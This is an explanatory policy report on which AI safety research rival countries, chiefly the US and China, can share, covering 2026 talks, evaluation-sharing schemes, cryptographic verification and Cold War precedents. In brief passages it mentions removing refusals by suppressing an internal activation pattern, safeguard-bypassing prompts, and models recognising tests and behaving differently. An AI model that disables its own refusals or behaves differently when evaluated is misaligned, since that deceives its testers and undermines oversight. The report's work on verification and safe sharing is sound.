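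Chatham House notes that the Trump administration generally prefers bilateral partnerships to multilateral bodies. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models, which would exclude most countries. The June cutoff gave even close allies a reason to look for alternatives. The EU's technology chief called it "another wake-up call", and governments in some 46 countries are already paying for about 135 national AI projects, according to Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*. More national models would give institutes more to test without US permission, but would also create more developers with secrets to protect.

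Singapore's institute has worked with both America's CAISI and China's BAAI, which shows that a country can still cooperate with both sides. Singapore belongs to the American-led Pax Silica but not to China's WAICO. Much of the institute's published joint testing has covered subjects that are not very sensitive, such as how models handle different languages and whether they leak office data, so its partners have had to reveal little.

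Singapore depends on others for chips and frontier models. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that companies will divert them to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The rule shouldn't affect the Singaporean institute much while it tests models over the internet. There is no public sign that Washington has asked Singapore to give up its Chinese research partners, though the rule shows that Washington could make it harder to keep them.

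### Does rivalry prevent cooperation?

In 2026, talks usually went ahead even when one side added a restriction or made an accusation, which suggests that rivalry does not simply prevent cooperation.

| 2026 | Restriction or accusation | Official talks |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | White House memo and diplomatic cable on distillation | Trump and Xi discuss an AI dialogue in Beijing |
| September | Three agencies accuse six Chinese companies (September 8) | Governments agree on a dialogue and an incident channel (by September 25) |
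| November | Chip and remote-access rule takes effect (November 19) | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen (November 19) |

The April memo came as Trump was preparing for the Beijing trip, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China responded to the September accusation by threatening countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but it also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI. Neither government publicly required the other to lift its restrictions before they could talk about safety.

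Bessent similarly treats competition and cooperation as separate matters. He said in a November interview that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, and he also argued there that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

This is good evidence that rivalry does not prevent official talks, but much weaker evidence about joint research, which the 2026 agreements did not require. The talks might also have produced more if the two governments had trusted each other. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, but he still expected some cooperation where the two countries' interests overlap.

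Chen also thought later meetings could discuss distillation itself. One useful and fairly modest topic would be how a company can tell whether a user is evaluating its model or distilling it, since both governments want foreign models tested but don't want their own companies' models copied.

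## Which safety research can rival countries share at acceptable risk?

Rival countries can share general test methods, reporting standards and research on verification at fairly low risk. They should not share dangerous test questions, working jailbreaks or unreleased model weights. Most other work has to be judged case by case, because researchers can often publish part of a project safely and withhold the rest.

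### Four risks and four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways joint safety research could harm a participating country. It could advance what the world's best AI models can do, help a rival catch up, expose secrets unrelated to AI, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm directly.

They assess these risks for research on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means technical ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including companies' safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the software and computers that researchers share.

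| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

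Verification research is relatively safe to share because verification mostly confirms what one side has already claimed. For example, proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't teach anyone to train a better model. The main danger is that one side could build a hidden flaw into the verification tools and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

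Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they record what all the parties already know. For the same reason, the parties may learn little from them. Protocols are also more political than research, since governments and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

A shared computing cluster could run large safety experiments, but a partner could also use it to train a harmful model. Software for running tests is much less risky to share, and Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses Britain's. The tests themselves are more sensitive because testers may have to share elicitation techniques or specialist knowledge about weapons. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

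These ratings are expert judgments of risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a government could reasonably accept a moderate risk for an important evaluation and refuse even a minimal risk for a protocol with no benefit.

The later Singapore Consensus (2026) is more optimistic about evaluations. It lists some risk evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, as suitable for cooperation between competitors. It also suggests that companies and governments share their risk thresholds, the results at which they would consider a model too dangerous. A threshold reveals much less than the test behind it. Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and the earlier one.

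Models have also become more capable since Bucknall and colleagues wrote. Bengio and colleagues report that models now outperform experts with PhDs on some benchmarks of biological and chemical abilities that could be misused. That makes good tests of these abilities more valuable, but also makes a leak of their contents more harmful.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes furthest, calling for both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling models. The think tank argues that the United States might gain from publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the findings into open-weight models used around the world.

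The think tank also makes the doubtful claim that better alignment gives no country a lasting competitive advantage. Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as safer. According to Bengio and colleagues, worries about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents. A method that made agents more reliable would therefore help whoever sold them. The case for publishing anyway is that a serious accident in China could harm Americans more than the lost sales would.

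### Five kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate interpretability and say little about safeguards. The table extends their approach to both and separates test methods from the questions testers ask.

| Kind of work | What sharing could reveal | Who else could benefit | Lower-risk version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How to bring out a model's best performance | Developers who want stronger models | Rules for sampling, grading and reporting |
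| Test datasets | Expert knowledge in the questions and answers | Weapon makers, hackers, and developers who train on the test | Harmless tasks, and descriptions of dangerous ones |
| Safeguards | Where a defence is weak | People trying to get past it | General designs and overall results |
| Interpretability | How a model produces its answers | Developers, and people who want to remove refusals | Studies of open-weight models |
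| Verification | Details of chips and data-centre security | Spies and saboteurs | Open designs that both sides try to break |

The Network has already published its guidance on test methods, so Chinese institutes can use it without joining. Elicitation for dangerous tasks is the sensitive part, but two institutes could agree to give a model ten attempts at each question without telling each other which prompts worked best.

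The risk of sharing datasets varies more. Questions that test whether a model makes up facts or gives biased answers reveal little that matters to national security. But a set of questions about hacking or weapons may contain knowledge that took experts years to acquire, and the answers are even riskier to share than the questions.

The risk of sharing safeguard research depends on whether the model is open or closed. The company that runs a closed model can keep some details of its filters secret, and publishing them would help attackers. Attackers can study an open-weight model for as long as they like, so its safeguards have to work even against people who know how they were made. Their designers therefore lose little by explaining them to a rival.

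Filtering dangerous material out of training data, which Bengio and colleagues recommend developing jointly, is harder to classify. The general method is safe to share. But a trained filter that recognises text about weapons can also be used to collect it, so institutes should be more careful about sharing the filter than about describing how they built it.

Interpretability research could help both countries detect a model that is deceiving its testers. But it could also help developers improve their models, or help users stop a model from refusing requests. Researchers have already found that suppressing a single pattern of internal activity can prevent refusals in some open-weight models. Joint studies of older open-weight models would be a sensible start, since both countries can already examine them.

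### Testing for dangerous biological help

Suppose two rival institutes want to know whether a new open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon. Each writes 200 difficult questions about laboratory work and tests the model on its own computers. They could divide their material like this:

| Public | Exchanged as summary scores | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test, model version and main settings | Overall score and its uncertainty | Questions and correct answers |
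| Number of questions, and how experts checked them | Score of an older model on the same questions | Full records of what the model wrote |
| General grading rules | How often the model refused | Prompts that got past its safeguards |
| A few harmless sample questions | How often it ran out of tokens or gave no answer | Which steps towards a weapon it helped with most |

The institutes should keep the detailed breakdown secret because a weapon maker could use it to choose which model to ask about each step. Even the overall score might help a criminal choose which model to download. The institutes could exchange the score privately and warn the developer before publishing anything.

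The institutes can compare results without exchanging questions because both also test the older model. Say the first institute finds that the older model answers 40% of its questions correctly and the new one 70%. The second institute's questions are easier, and its scores are 55% and 80%. The raw scores differ, but the odds of a correct answer rise by a similar factor, 3.5 in the first test (70/30 divided by 40/60) and about 3.3 in the second. With only 200 questions in each set, chance could easily account for the difference between 3.5 and 3.3, so the two institutes agree about how much the new model has improved.

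If they disagreed, they would need to find out why without sharing their logs. The last two items in the middle column would help. For example, a count of missing answers would show a problem like the one in Japan AISI's first test of GLM-5.3 without disclosing any biology.

A model's correct answers don't prove that a beginner could do the laboratory work with its help. Researchers test this with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Rival institutes could design one together using a harmless laboratory task, publish the method, and keep any more sensitive version private.

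### Checking a result without seeing the model

The biology test is easier to run because both institutes can download the model. If the model is closed, its developer will want to hide the weights from the foreign institute, and the institute will want to hide its questions from the developer. Secure hardware could protect both:

1. Both sides inspect the test program and agree on what it may release, such as one overall score.
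2. A chip loads the program into a protected area and produces a signed statement identifying the program.
3. The developer and the institute check the statement. They then send the weights and the questions in encrypted form, which only the protected area can unlock.
4. The program runs the test, releases a signed score and deletes everything else.

This is called confidential computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes it as potentially very useful for checking international agreements. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes that keep test questions private.

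Both sides would have to trust the chip, though. Chinese and American institutes might each suspect that the other country's chip had a backdoor, and people with physical access to such chips have broken their protection before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also discusses a proposal to monitor the network connections instead, using devices in enclosures that are hard to open without leaving a trace. Because these devices would work separately from the AI chip, they could reveal less about its design.

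Cryptography can remove the need to trust the other side's chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights. It then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that the model with that fingerprint gave the reported answers. The other side can check the proof without seeing the weights. In the simplest version, the developer sees the questions, so this method suits public or single-use tests better than secret ones.

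Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, so it is impractical for a full test of a frontier model today. Checking a random sample of answers would reduce the computation needed. Suppose the developer commits to 1,000 answers before it knows which ones the other side will check, and 50 of them are fake. Requiring proofs for 60 randomly chosen answers would expose at least one fake about 96% of the time.

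Neither technique can show that the testers brought out the model's best performance, or rule out that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. A developer could also submit a weak model and hide a stronger one. To catch that, inspectors would have to account for the developer's chips and how it used them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions for verification do not exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. Inspections need less new technology but reveal more, since a visitor may learn what hardware a data centre has and how its owner protects it. Countries that want to avoid intrusive visits therefore have a reason to fund the technical research early. The staged plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature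 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with information sharing and research on verification, and leaves the formal agreement until later.

### What the United States and the Soviet Union shared

The United States and the Soviet Union began formal scientific exchanges in 1958. They later cooperated on measuring each other's nuclear tests, a problem much closer to AI verification. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. In 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. A treaty limiting the size of tests, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990.

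This experiment is a good precedent for letting unofficial scientists try out a method before governments adopt it. But both sides can express the size of a nuclear explosion in the same unit, and the explosion shakes the ground far away. There is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help a hacker, and an observer outside a data centre can't easily tell a dangerous training run from ordinary work. Relations were also improving in 1988, so the experiment doesn't show what scientists can achieve when relations are getting worse.

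The United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks for nuclear weapons, to help prevent a Soviet accident. This sharing was less risky because the locks did not make warheads more powerful. Soviet leaders also had reason to want the locks, which would strengthen their control over their own weapons.

AI safeguards are often harder to separate from the model. The training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests uses much the same methods as the training that makes it helpful. A company may also lose customers if its safeguards are strict. The closest AI equivalents to the nuclear locks are simple measures such as filtering training data or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A rival can adopt these without learning much about how to build a stronger model.

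Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country being observed could examine the observation aircraft before it flew, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Similarly, a developer could provide the computers for a joint test as long as the foreign institute could check them. But even well-designed inspections last only as long as governments support them. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

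### The case for working with a rival

Supporters of cooperation argue that the danger is shared, and point to the 2026 incidents involving American and Chinese models. Many people who build the models share this concern. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The software developer Willison (2026) lists the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic among the signatories. The signatories warned that AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it, especially as AI does more of the work of building AI.

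The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and it does not define the tools. Much of the request is therefore for research, which rivals could do together before deciding whether to use the tools. The letter is good evidence of concern inside American companies but offers little evidence on whether Chinese developers would cooperate.

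Talks can also serve a country's own security. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said they show Washington where Chinese AI is going and what its weaknesses are, and mentioned the possibility of exploiting those weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade American sceptics, but it would give Chinese officials a good reason to say less.

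Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", according to China Daily. The two countries would first share a little information about incidents and then share more over time, which limits what either side can lose at the start.

### The case against

Sceptics worry first that sharing research will leak capabilities, for example through elicitation techniques that end up in a rival's products. This is a strong argument against sharing everything, but it gives little reason to withhold grading rules or statistical methods.

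They also doubt promises that nobody can check, and a broken promise to slow down could be especially damaging. If the leading country agrees to develop AI at half speed, and its rival agrees too but secretly continues at full speed, the leader loses half a month of its lead for every month the cheating goes unnoticed. If inspectors take six months to discover it, an eight-month lead shrinks to five months and a three-month lead disappears. Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones include both three and eight months, so the case for slowing down depends heavily on how quickly inspectors could detect cheating.

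A related fear is strategic delay, in which a country that is behind could use long negotiations to catch up while its rival waits. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI, wins. The Center for American Progress reports that on September 8, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The think tank points out that Chinese cooperation could in principle change that calculation, but might not.

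These last two objections apply mainly to agreements to slow down AI development. Two institutes can compare tests of an older open-weight model without either country slowing down.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without letting China take the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic countries coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that these countries then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

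In the essay, Amodei also asks Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He predicted that such measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again supported both coordination with China and export controls. He opposed a complete pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

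The two halves of this position are consistent from an American point of view, because a country with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken, even if its rival cheats for a while. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar argument, hoping that a commanding lead for democracies by 2028 would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. But the plan gives China little reason to take part, because China would have to accept inspections while the United States tried to keep it behind.

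Chinese critics make much the same point. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by acknowledging the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to slow China's AI development. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source competitors. Global Times is a state-linked newspaper and chose critics who agreed with each other, but Anthropic does have a commercial interest in restrictions on its rivals. Stan also reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But according to Global Times, the ministry made its comments days before the essay appeared, and they were about distillation.

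The criticism also comes from outside China. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding compares Anthropic's beliefs about China to religious dogma and says the company is unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

China's state television was more constructive in a post that, according to the Center for American Progress, many people read as a signal of Beijing's conditions for talks. The broadcaster asked China and the United States to distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and said the United States should first show that any rules would apply equally to its own companies. The think tank also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm.

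Distinguishing common threats from areas of competition would help both governments decide what to share. Both want to prevent a model from helping terrorists make a biological weapon, but they compete to sell the better programming assistant. Hacking is harder to classify, because both governments want to stop criminals from attacking them with AI but may also want to use AI for their own hacking. Biology is therefore probably a better subject for a first joint test, provided that the institutes keep the test questions secret.
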